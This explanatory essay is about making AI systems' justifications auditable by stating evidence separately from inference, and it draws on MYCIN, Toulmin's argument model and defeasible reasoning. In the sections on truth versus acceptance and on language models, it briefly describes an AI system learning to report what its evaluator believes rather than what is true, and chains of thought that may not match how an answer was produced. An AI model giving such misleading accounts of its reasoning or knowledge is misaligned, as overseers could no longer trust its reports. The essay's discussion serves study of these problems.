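# Auditable justifications from AI systems: stating evidence and inference separately

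## What a machine justification is, and why its parts need separating

A justification is the set of reasons someone offers for believing a claim, whether or not those reasons led them to make it. An AI system asked whether a drug is safe for a child, or whether a firm is likely to repay a loan, will usually include a few sentences on why its answer is right. Those sentences tend to mix what the system found with what it concluded from its findings. An auditable justification states the two separately, so that someone other than its producer can check each against stated criteria. This check is called an audit.

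### An example, taken apart

Suppose a council lowers the speed limit on a road. Police recorded 40 injury crashes there in the year before the change and 28 in the year after. A councillor asks an AI system whether the change worked, and the system replies, "Police data show that the lower limit prevented crashes: injury crashes fell from 40 to 28, or by 30%."

The claim, the statement that the justification has to support, is that the lower limit prevented crashes. A justification supports its claim with evidence and inference steps. Evidence is anything the justification starts from that others can inspect, such as a passage, a record, a measurement or the output of a program. An inference step goes from evidence, or from earlier conclusions, to a new conclusion. The reply combines evidence and two quite different inference steps in one sentence.

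| Part of the reply | What it is | How an auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 crashes, then 28 | Evidence | Look up the police records |
| A fall of 30% | Inference step: 12 fewer out of 40 | Redo the arithmetic |
| The lower limit prevented crashes | Inference step: from a fall to its cause | Ask what rule the step relies on, and whether it holds here |

The arithmetic leaves no room for doubt. If the counts are right, the fall is 30%. The step to a cause needs a rule, something like "when crashes fall after a limit comes down, the lower limit made them fall", and the system never states it. (Argumentation theorists call such a rule a warrant.)

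An auditor who checks the police files may find that both counts match the system's and still reject the claim. A bypass may have opened that spring and taken away a third of the traffic. The police may have begun breath-testing drivers on the same road. Or the count of 40 may have come from an unusually bad year, which may be why the council acted, and the count would then probably have fallen even under the old limit. Any of these possibilities would weaken the rule, even though the counts are correct.

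The wording of the reply makes this hard to notice. "Police data show" attributes a causal judgement to the police that no police officer made. A councillor who follows the reference will find the two numbers and may well think they confirm the whole sentence. A better reply would give the two counts and their source, then the 30% fall, and then the causal conclusion, marked as the system's own and as resting on the assumption that nothing else affecting crashes had changed. The auditor could then accept the counts and the percentage but reject the causal conclusion, and the council would still have a figure it can use.

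### Justification and explanation

An explanation, as the term is used here, is an account of why the system produced its output. An explanation of the speed-limit reply might be that the system's training text contained many articles in which lower limits and fewer crashes appeared together, and that the councillor's question triggered that association. This could be true and still give the council no reason to believe anything about its own road. Crash counts from similar roads that kept the old limit would give the council a reason, even if the system had reached its answer by loose association.

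*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the field can learn from the social sciences, draws the same boundary. A justification tells people why a decision is good, and need not describe how the decision was actually made. But *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) found that some researchers use "justification" as a synonym for "explanation", some treat it as a sub-theme of explanation, and others keep the two as distinct categories. Readers of this literature therefore have to check what each writer means by either word.

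*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies philosophers' finer distinctions between kinds of reasons to AI. Normative reasons count in favour of doing something, motivating reasons are those a person acts on, and explanatory reasons account for why the person acted, though how exactly to characterise each is disputed. In the book's example, Peter's betrayal of John is one reason and John's knowledge of it is another. John would cite the betrayal in his own defence, while an observer explaining his behaviour would need to mention what he knew. A justification for a claim is closest to a normative reason because it has to count in favour of the claim.

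The same book argues that describing a system's internal workings does not justify its output. If a system rates a loan applicant called Lucie as high risk, she is entitled to a justification only because the rating makes a claim about her, whereas a bare number would need none. The book's central thesis is that nobody can find the content of such a claim by examining the system's internal computational structure. If that is right, we could have a complete account of the computation and still not know what the system had claimed about Lucie, let alone whether the claim was reasonable. The thesis is philosophically contested, but the need for a separate justification does not depend on it, and lawyers have argued for one on other grounds. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), on credit scoring under the EU's consumer credit directive, holds that formulae and the numerical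 values of weights are of no use to the person refused a loan. It names the Berlin data protection authority as the first to require a justification when a decision involves automated processing.

On a rival view of what people need, a decision is "justified" when the system has passed adequate tests and behaves reliably. At a 2022 panel reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Boris Babic of Toronto agreed that people put too much weight on mechanistic explanations. Babic compared after-the-fact explanations of opaque models to a court clerk explaining a refusal of parole by the prisoner's orange shirt, a rationale that fits the data but helps no one. He noted that patients take prescription drugs without understanding the biochemistry, because they trust the regulatory process.

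Test results are a reason to believe what a system says in general, but they help less with a particular answer. If a system is right about roads nine times in ten, the council still cannot tell whether the answer about its own road is wrong. If it is wrong, the track record will not show whether the fault lies in the counts or in the causal step, but the reasons given for that answer can.

Justifications can also mislead. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, warns that a justification may be meant only to win belief, such as an assurance that the best physicians in the country supplied a system's knowledge. Such a statement may persuade doctors to adopt the system without teaching them anything about its limits. The reader, or an auditor on the reader's behalf, has to decide whether a justification is any good.

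### Where a language model's statements come from

Most of the systems that now write justifications are language models. A language model is a program that computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text. It writes by doing this repeatedly, adding a word or fragment each time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Further training then shapes how it answers. The parameters store what the model learns, and researchers call this stored information parametric memory. A model may state a date correctly even though its parameters do not record which document the date came from.

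Material can also reach the model from outside. In retrieval, search software finds passages in a collection and inserts them into the model's input text. A tool is another program that the model can call, such as a calculator or a database, and tool output is what that program returns. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement for an "agent", a model that carries out a task over many steps. Surrounding software formats the instructions, passes the model's requests to the tools, adds the results to the running text, and repeats the cycle until a stopping condition is met. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text they produce while working towards an answer. It looks like a record of the reasoning, but it may not match the process that produced the answer.

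The councillor can't tell from the sentence "crashes fell from 40 to 28" where the model got the numbers, because the model writes equally fluent sentences whatever the source. It may have produced the numbers from parametric memory, which leaves the auditor with nothing to inspect and no help finding the police records. If it instead copied them from a retrieved police report or received them from a database query, the auditor can inspect the page or the query output.

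### DENDRAL and MYCIN

Earlier AI systems did not have this problem, or had it in a milder form. In *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*, Lederberg recalls that he and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began work in early 1965 on a program to identify organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that turns molecules into ions and measures their masses. His example of the difficulty also illustrates the gap between evidence and conclusion. Ethanol and methyl ether both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, so both have a mass of 46.041866. A chemist cannot tell from the mass alone, however accurately measured, which of the two is in the sample. Chemists usually identify the compound from the fragments into which the molecule breaks inside the instrument, together with rules about how molecules break.

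DENDRAL worked through such problems by elimination. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*, it searched a tree of possible atomic arrangements, ruled out those that broke structural constraints, and chose the one that best matched the instrument's data. Bruce Buchanan and others at Stanford had derived its rules from long interviews with experts and written them in code, so a chemist could inspect why the program rejected a candidate. The rules took years of work, and after more than a decade the program still handled only certain families of compounds.

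The Stanford group built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* attributes the program's use of rules largely to the experience with DENDRAL. Rule 009, for instance, concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (a certainty of 0.8) that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program kept a "history tree" of each consultation. For every goal, the tree recorded the question MYCIN had asked the physician or the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and, if not, why.

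The physician could query this record and tell its evidence from its inferences. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether an infection had begun in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. The program displayed the rule it was trying to apply, listing the conditions already established separately from the one still open. The physician then typed HOW to ask about two of the established conditions. MYCIN had inferred the organism's oxygen requirements, so it cited Rule 027 and its certainty of 0.8. The physician had supplied the gram stain, so MYCIN printed "You said so" with the number of the question the physician had answered.

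MYCIN's record was still incomplete. Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students and found, as he reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, that the program could state them but not justify them. One rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people mind having black teeth. MYCIN contained none of these reasons. Physicians, too, very often could not justify rules that they believed and followed. Even a satisfying justification might be false. Medical students had long learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, but biological research has since discredited that explanation.

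Some later systems tried to supply the missing reasons. William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) could justify a recommendation from background knowledge. But a stored reason for a rule also has to be checked. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that his group had once thought of such reasons as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He had come to see them as rationales composed after the fact that help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

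An auditor of a language model usually has less to inspect than MYCIN's users had. An agent's log records which tools ran and what they returned, so it may contain part of the evidence, but no numbered rule lies behind the sentence that says what the evidence means. Ríos-García and colleagues, who take DENDRAL as their point of comparison, examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains and labelled the steps in each trace, the written record of a run. The agent gathered a result and continued without using it in 68% of traces, and proposed a hypothesis without designing a test for it in 53%.

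These figures need some care because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models under study. The versions tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. Ignoring a result is also sometimes harmless. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mainly required following a known procedure, and agents often did well on those. This is a problem for judging a justification by whether the answer was right, since an agent can succeed without using evidence in its own trace.

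### The two questions of an audit

Anyone auditing a justification has to check whether the evidence is sound and whether the conclusion follows from it. For the speed-limit claim, the auditor would check the evidence by asking the police whether they recorded 40 and 28 injury crashes on this stretch of road, over twelve full months each time and with the same definition of an injury. To check the conclusion, the auditor would ask someone who understands traffic whether a drop of that size after a change of limit is good reason to attribute the drop to the new limit.

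A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to the other. If the 28 turns out to cover only ten months, the claim fails however carefully the road was compared with its neighbours. It also fails if a bypass opened, even with a certified copy of the police file. The two questions also require different work, and often different people to do it. A records clerk can verify the counts without having a view on what causes crashes. MYCIN's answers already separated evidence from inference, because "You said so" referred to the physician's own observation and a rule number referred to the rule. When a system delivers a single fluent paragraph, the auditor has to separate them first, and may get it wrong.

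A claim can be true even if its justification fails an audit. The lower limit may well have prevented crashes on that road, but the system has not given the council good enough reason to think so. If the justification kept its parts separate, the council can at least see whether it needs better counts or a better argument.

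## What counts as evidence

Suppose the system in the speed-limit example also cites a road-safety institute's report as finding that lower limits prevent crashes. If the councillor takes the citation at face value, they accept at once that the report exists, that it contains this finding, and that the finding is true.

When an AI system cites page 12 of an institute's report as evidence that lower speed limits prevent crashes, three things need separate checks: whether the report exists, whether page 12 contains the finding, and whether the finding is correct. A librarian can do the first check without opening the report, and any reader can do the second without knowing much about roads. The third requires someone to examine how the institute counted crashes and what it compared them with. Tests of citation accuracy measure how often a model's references exist and contain what the model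 credits to them, so they cover only the first two checks. A model can pass these tests by quoting a mistaken report word for word, and it can fail them while stating an undisputed fact if it invents the reference.

If the institute has usually been right about roads, its statement is a reason to believe the finding. But that reason depends on a judgement about the institute, and a bare reference doesn't include that judgement.

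### Four hard cases

An abstract can overstate the results of its own paper. For example, a paper's table might show that crashes fell on seven of twelve roads with new speed limits and rose on the other five, while its abstract announces that lower limits prevent crashes. A system that cites the paper for this claim cites it accurately, and an auditor can find the sentence, but the table gives it very little support. The abstract is good evidence of what the researchers concluded from the table. A system should therefore cite the table for the counts, and either attribute the conclusion to the researchers or draw its own. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts even claims in scientific papers in the same class as tweets, because somebody wrote them and they may be false.

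Suppose an agent never opens a police report and works from another model's summary, which gives the figure 28. The agent has evidence of what that model wrote. It is a further claim that the police report contains the figure, and another that the police counted correctly. If the agent writes "according to the police report", the auditor won't know that the agent didn't read the report unless the reference names the summary. The summary is useful for finding the right page of the report, which is the evidence for the figure.

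Tool output is only sometimes safer evidence. If a calculator returns 30% for 12 out of 40, that settles the matter unless the program has a bug, because the claim is about arithmetic. An instrument's reading can be reported accurately and still be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and from then on always shows "no wind", even if a gale is blowing. In this example, a capable system that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from what it knew before. A database query falls between the calculator and the anemometer. The auditor can rerun it and get 28 again, but still needs to check whether it covered twelve months or ten.

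When a model makes a claim from parametric memory, people can observe only that it wrote the sentence, which is evidence about the model. The sentence is a reason to believe the claim only if the model has been accurate on similar questions, and then the evidence is the test results, which people can inspect. A human witness who relies on memory can at least tell a court where she was standing, but a model asked for its source may produce a plausible reference from the same memory.

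A recalled answer can also look like an inferred one. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a model that receives observations of an orbit and answers that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The model may have worked this out from the observations, or it may have recognised the setting and recalled Newton's law. Because the task is so familiar, the answer does not show which. Generating a new orbit does not help, because the same well-known law still applies. The researchers therefore use synthetic universes, in which they can vary whether the evidence agrees with what the model already expects.

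Observations that support a law do so however the model arrived at it. But the auditor can't treat the model's answer as extra confirmation, as if a second scientist had analysed the data independently. A claim the model recalls isn't evidence for what it asserts, though it can serve as a lead towards a record, or as an assumption if the justification labels it as one.

### Communication acts and latent claims

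*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system on the difference between someone making a claim and the claim being true. An ordinary language model learns from text in which the two look alike, so it learns what people would write. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research programme, describes the aim as finding out whether a claim is true, more than whether someone would make it.

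The proposed Predictor is a program that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, software converts all source material into two kinds of records. A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a computation that has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, venue and time. Most text becomes a communication act by default. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true, and so can a record that somebody made a false claim. The Predictor can therefore learn from what people write without treating it as fact.

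The Predictor treats the claims inside communication acts as latent variables, quantities that nobody has observed directly and that it has to estimate. When the Predictor learns from a record of the form "agent A asserts x", a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain the assertion, such as statements about A's motives. The training rules require these statements to include "x is true". The Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to x itself, even in fields where it has no measurements to learn from.

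The target for these probabilities is the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ(y | c) = P₀(y | c, Dₙ). This is the probability that a starting distribution P₀ gives to statement y in context c, once updated on all n records in the dataset Dₙ. P₀ is meant to be neutral between outcomes and to favour short descriptions of how the world works.

Suppose the council's press office announces that the lower limit prevented crashes. The announcement enters the dataset as "the press office stated on 3 March that the lower limit prevented crashes". It is certain that the office said this, but not that the limit prevented crashes. Imagine 100 towns like this one. The limit worked in 50 of them, so the Predictor starts at 50%. Press offices like to announce successes. They announce success in 45 of the 50 towns where the limit worked, and also in 30 of the 50 where it didn't. The limit worked in 45 of the 75 towns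 with an announcement, so the announcement raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

Ten newspapers then reprint the announcement. They would have reprinted it whether or not it was right, so these ten additional communication acts leave the probability at 60%. Later, the road's traffic counters show that traffic has fallen by a third, which is a factual observation. If a drop like that occurs in 5 of the 45 towns where the limit worked and in 15 of the 30 where it didn't, the probability falls to 5 in 20, or 25%. The record that the press office made its statement doesn't change.

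Bengio gave a starker example of repetition in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that the Predictor need not accept that the Earth is flat, however many people say so, because it can better explain their statements as a false belief they share for psychological and cultural reasons. That explanation also fits everything else known about the planet.

### Truth or acceptance

The paper sets requirements for the sorting software but gives no finished algorithm, so somebody still has to decide which statements to record as facts. That is difficult even for one of the paper's own examples of a verified fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun". Astronomers inferred this rather than reading it off an instrument, and almost everyone now accepts it. A Predictor that learns from such labels might come to use "x is true" to mean "well-informed people accept x". As long as the labellers were right, both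 meanings would fit the factual records equally well.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict instead of the code's correctness, and the difference will appear only with faults that the engineer would miss. They call a system that answers with the evaluator's beliefs an evaluation simulator. Their theorem shows that when an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a simulator if the method does not favor any of the systems that do equally well in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn, every fully capable system will be a simulator. The paper extends these results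 to non-agentic systems and mentions the Scientist AI by name, which is the design that includes the Predictor. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that their training does favor the ordinary meaning of "true" over "accepted". A single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain measurements, articles in several languages, and disputes. An explanation based on what people accept needs a separate account for each setting. Facts also constrain one another, because contradictory claims can't both be true even though people can make both. If the Predictor gave "true" a different meaning, its account of the world would be longer and less coherent, and it would have to make up for that with better predictions.

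This is plausible where measurements are plentiful and people disagree, but much less so where nearly everyone shares an error. For example, one discredited medical lesson held that bacteria eat the glucose in spinal fluid. "Physicians accept this" predicts what the teachers said at least as well as the biology does. A Predictor that learned from those lessons could honestly give the explanation a high probability, so its answer would not reveal which meaning of "true" it had learned. Its response to a new measurement against the explanation could reveal this. If the Predictor tracks the world, its probability for "bacteria eat the glucose" should drop while its probability for "physicians believe that bacteria eat the glucose" stays the same.

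The authors treat the point as an assumption that needs testing. They suggest asking about the same claim in both forms and checking whether the answers are consistent, and they concede that the problem of drawing out what a system knows is "not fully resolved". When a listener at the talk asked which part of the programme might be hard, Bengio named this one. He had arguments that the latent claims should keep their ordinary meaning but could not completely rule out that they would drift.

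### Observation and theory

An older difficulty with factual observations is what philosophers call theory-ladenness. Norwood Russell Hanson in 1958 and Thomas Kuhn in 1962 argued that what scientists observe depends on the theories they already hold. Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Tycho, who believes the Earth stands still, sees the Sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn to reveal a stationary Sun. Kuhn noted that at least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781, astronomers had recorded a star where Uranus must have been.

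The crash count is theory-laden too. An officer who writes "injury crash" has applied a definition of injury, and the file omits unreported crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* quotes Longino as saying that even data in their original state are "not free from researchers' value- and theory-laden selection and organization". If she is right, it may seem impossible to separate evidence from inference, which would leave an audit with no starting point.

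The definition of an injury shaped the police count but didn't fix it at 28. Officers who firmly believed in the lower limit could still have had to write down 45. The early observers of Uranus mistook it for a star, but later astronomers used the positions they recorded to work out its orbit. *Theory and Observation in the Philosophy of Science* similarly concludes that the arguments show at most that we cannot distinguish observation from theory by treating observation as non-theoretical.

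A practical response is to record the judgements that went into the data. A seminar handout by Bakshi describes the philosopher Nora Boyd's notion of enriched evidence, which means results plus information about how people generated them, from the original records through every stage of processing. The figure of 28 would then come with the definition of injury, the stretch of road and the months covered. An auditor who thought the definition too narrow could object and perhaps recount.

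### Data, phenomena and claims

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, argued that scientific theories explain phenomena, such as lead's melting at about 327°C, rather than what people observe. They held that scientists infer phenomena from data, such as thermometer readings. The readings vary from trial to trial with the instrument, the purity of the sample and the care of the observer, and perhaps none equals the melting point, so the chemist estimates it from the whole series. Schindler, in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness*, points out that phenomena in this sense are usually unobservable.

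The distinction somewhat weakens Hanson's and Kuhn's challenge. A theory of why lead melts at that temperature will be about the bonds between its atoms, and a student can read a thermometer without having heard of that theory. The reading depends on a theory of how thermometers work, but that isn't the theory being tested.

It also shows a step left unstated in the speed-limit reply. The counts of 40 and 28 are data, the improvement in the road's safety is a phenomenon, and the claim that the lower limit made the road safer is an explanation of that phenomenon. An unusually bad first year would cast doubt on the phenomenon, since the road may be as dangerous as ever, while a bypass would cast doubt only on the explanation. Woodward (1989) observed that claims about phenomena can go wrong in more complex and subtle ways than claims about data, including through uncontrolled background factors,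 mistakes in statistical analysis, and effects that the instruments themselves produce.

*Making contact with observations* objects that theories do predict data once scientists add auxiliary hypotheses, such as assumptions about instruments and conditions. This seems right, and it makes the distinction that Bogen and Woodward drew less sharp. Justifications can still be audited, because they can list their auxiliary hypotheses alongside their other assumptions.

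Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who has studied how biologists share data, argues that data have no fixed evidential meaning. On her relational view, data are things such as photographs, samples and numbers that people keep because they might support some claim, and they become evidence only when someone uses them to support a particular one. A councillor uses the police count of 28 as evidence about the safety of the road. A researcher who finds 35 injury crashes in the ambulance records for the same road and year could use the same police count as evidence that the police miss crashes.

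This is compatible with the scheme of Bengio and colleagues, which labels each record before anyone has asked a question. The label marks only what sort of event the record describes, an utterance or a measurement, and leaves open which claims the record supports. The press office's announcement is a communication act whatever anyone uses it for. It is weak evidence that the limit worked, but very good evidence that the council wanted people to think it did.

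Evidence is a role that a statement plays within one justification, and the same statement can be the conclusion of another. The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use to show how a latent quantity can become an observed one, illustrates this. Astronomers inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so the position was then a conclusion. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated place, and its observed position became evidence for the theory behind the calculation. The irregularities were also a conclusion, which astronomers had drawn from recorded positions of Uranus, including some by observers who had mistaken it for a star.

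A statement can serve as evidence only if others can inspect it, so a claim from a model's parametric memory doesn't qualify. If someone disputes the statement, it becomes a conclusion that needs its own support. For example, if the council doubts the police count, "there were 28 injury crashes" becomes a conclusion drawn from 28 accident forms, and the forms become the evidence. An auditor can stop tracing the support back at something that both sides can inspect and neither disputes. If next year's road budget starts from the statement that the road became safer, its auditor will need to be able to trace that statement back to the crash counts.

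## What links evidence to a conclusion

Suppose the councillor and the auditor both accept the police counts of 40 and 28 but disagree about whether the lower limit prevented crashes. Their dispute is about the inference step, so the auditor needs to know what rule the step relies on and what would overturn it.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises (the statements the step starts from) are true. The step from the counts 40 and 28 to a fall of 30% is deductive. Pollock says in *Defeasible Reasoning* that nobody can rationally deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without also denying one of its premises. An auditor who rejects the 30% therefore has to reject one of the counts.

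An inductive step generalises from observed cases. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, may conclude that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia overturns this conclusion, although every swan seen earlier is still white. A council makes an inductive step if it expects fewer crashes on the next road where it lowers the speed limit because crashes decreased on most roads where it has already done so.

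An abductive step, which philosophers often call inference to the best explanation, goes from a fact to whatever would best explain it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you hear that Tim and Harry, who had fallen out, have been jogging together, and you conclude that they are friends again. The step to "the lower limit prevented crashes" is also abductive, because it treats the limit as the best explanation of the fall. How good such a step is depends on which rival explanations the system considered. Older texts may use "abduction" differently. Douven (2025) points out in *Supplement to Abduction* that Charles Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation.

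### Toulmin's six parts

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout for arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), based on the questions a challenger might ask someone who has made a claim. Hitchcock and Verheij quote two of these questions in *Arguing on the Toulmin Model* (2006). The answer to "What have you got to go on?" is the grounds, or evidence, and the answer to "How do you get there?" is the warrant.

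In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject and the grounds are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. If the challenger doubts the warrant, the speaker can cite the British Nationality Acts as its backing. A qualifier, such as "presumably", states how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal names exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

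| Part | Its role | In the speed-limit example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the argument has to support | The lower limit prevented crashes |
| Grounds | The evidence for the claim | Police recorded 40 injury crashes in the year before the change and 28 in the year after |
| Warrant | The general rule behind the step | If injury crashes on a road fall after its limit comes down, you may take it that the lower limit prevented them |
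| Backing | The reason to trust the warrant | Studies in which crashes fell more on roads with new limits than on similar roads without them |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | The exceptions | Unless a bypass took traffic away, police began breath-testing drivers, or the year before was unusually bad |

The system's reply to the councillor contained only the claim and the grounds. The councillor could not tell that the claim also depended on studies of other roads, or whether the system knew of any.

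Hitchcock (2002) emphasises in *Toulmin's Warrants* that a warrant is always general. The rule about Bermuda covers Jane and Sarah as well as Harry, so people can test it on cases other than the one in dispute. Hitchcock gives the example of a jealous husband who concludes that his wife is having an affair because he saw her walking to the bus stop with a man from her office. His warrant would have to be that any married woman who walks to the bus stop with a man from her office is having an affair with him, a rule few people would accept once they saw it written down.

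The same step can have several possible warrants. People argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The warrant might be the rule that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or the rule that anything no more dangerous than some legal thing should be. When nobody can ask the arguer, Hitchcock advises looking for any justified rule that would license the step. In the speed limit example, a rule restricted to roads where traffic stayed the same probably has better backing than a rule for all roads. The auditor could accept the narrower rule and then check whether traffic stayed the same.

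### Carroll's regress

It may seem that a careful record should write down every warrant as one more premise. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue that shows why this can't be done. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, starts from a fragment of Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
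- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles therefore asks it to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has him write it in his notebook, but it still won't accept Z because it has not granted D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It grants D as well, and then needs a further premise, E. Months later, the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

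Each time Achilles turns the rule into a premise, he needs another rule to get from the longer list of premises to Z. At some point the reader has to draw the conclusion without a further instruction. The philosopher Peter Winch took this to mean that learning to infer is learning to do something, and that no set of written rules can fully describe how to apply rules.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted solution to Carroll's puzzle, and that many scholars doubt he had a specific purpose in writing the piece. With or without a solution, no audit record can make every rule explicit. This is also true of computers, because a stored rule does nothing until a program applies it, and if someone writes that program down as more rules, another program has to apply those.

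A system still has good reason to state its causal rule, because the rule might be false and people can test it on other roads. Carroll's premise C gives them nothing new to test, since anyone who doubts that Z follows from A and B will doubt C for the same reason. A record can therefore leave out the rules that both sides already apply, such as how to calculate a percentage, and state those that someone might reasonably dispute. A disputed rule needs its own support, just as disputed evidence does.

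### Whether warrants and premises can be told apart

The argumentation theorists van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger objected in 1984 that Toulmin's grounds and warrants are "totally indistinguishable" in practice. They imagined someone who supports "Harry is a British subject" by saying that a man born in Bermuda is a British subject. When asked how this supports her conclusion, she replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin had used Harry's birthplace as the grounds and the rule about Bermuda as the warrant, but she swaps their roles.

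Hitchcock replies that evidence and rules differ in role, and that the same sentence can serve as either. His example, from a later textbook by Toulmin and two colleagues, is "All the children in this class have been vaccinated." A school nurse who has checked every child's card can offer this as evidence about the class. A teacher can use it as a rule to conclude that Mia has been vaccinated because she is in the class. An auditor would check the nurse's evidence against the cards. For the teacher's rule, the auditor would also ask about exceptions, such as a child who joined last week.

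Hitchcock also tested the distinction on 50 arguments chosen at random from English-language books in a university library. In 49 of them he could easily pick out a warrant and tell it apart from the grounds, although the warrant was sometimes convoluted and hard to put into comprehensible English. In the remaining argument, from an early eighteenth-century dialogue about superstition, the claim and the reason shared no content from which he could form a general rule.

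This result is weaker than it looks because Hitchcock was defending the distinction and did the sorting himself. In most cases he also supplied a warrant the writer had left out. His sample suggests that a reader can nearly always construct a warrant, but it doesn't show that two readers would construct the same one.

Ordinary writers also leave out their warrants. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) applied Toulmin's layout to 40 online comments and forum posts about education. The writers almost never stated a warrant and did not use qualifiers, so the researchers dropped both from their version of the model. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) reports that when other researchers asked annotators to write the missing warrants, the results varied widely in depth and content.

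Habernal and colleagues also showed how much can depend on an unstated warrant. One commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. That reason supports a ban if most house cats face enemies, but if most don't, somebody could use it to argue that declawing should be legal. Paid online workers helped build 1,970 cases of this kind from comments on *New York Times* debates, each with one reason and two warrants that lead to opposite claims. They could not write such a pair of warrants for every argument, but the pairs they did write usually revealed an assumption that the commenter had not stated.

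James Freeman, another argumentation theorist, concludes that warrants don't belong in a diagram of an argument, because they are usually absent from the text and people are not aware of them when reasoning. Hitchcock finds this persuasive for existing texts, where an analyst who adds a warrant may distort what the writer meant. He would look for the warrant only when judging whether the argument is good. But an AI system's justification is a new text, so the system's designers can require it to state a warrant, though how well language models do this is a separate question. If the warrant is missing, two auditors may supply different ones and reach different verdicts on the same reply.

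Freeman's alternative is to treat the warrant as a premise that supports the claim only in combination with the others. For an audit, this mainly changes where the warrant is recorded, provided the added premise is a general rule. A problem arises when an analyst looks for whatever premise would make the argument deductively valid. Hitchcock proves that any such premise must rule out the case in which the grounds are true and the claim false, and the weakest one does only that. In the speed-limit example, it would be "It is not the case that crashes fell from 40 to 28 and the lower limit prevented none of them." Given the police counts, nobody can check this premise without already knowing whether the limit prevented any crashes. A general rule about lower limits is easier to check because it can be tested on other roads.

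### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Inductive and abductive steps are defeasible, meaning they can be reasonable and still give way to further information. In practice, we can't make them deductive by writing every exception into the rule, because we don't know all the exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes, in discussing laws of nature, that people have not yet met many of the exceptions and may be unable to imagine them. The rebuttal in Toulmin's layout can therefore list only the exceptions that somebody has thought of.

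Pollock calls information that overturns a defeasible step a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. Suppose you have seen only white swans and believe that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white, which is a rebutting defeater for your belief. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater because you can no longer rely on Herbert's word, even though you have no reason to doubt that he made the statement and it may still be true.

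Suppose roadside detectors on the council's road show that people drive as fast as they did before the change. A limit that slowed nobody down is unlikely to have prevented crashes, so the unchanged speeds are a rebutting defeater, meaning a reason to deny the claim.

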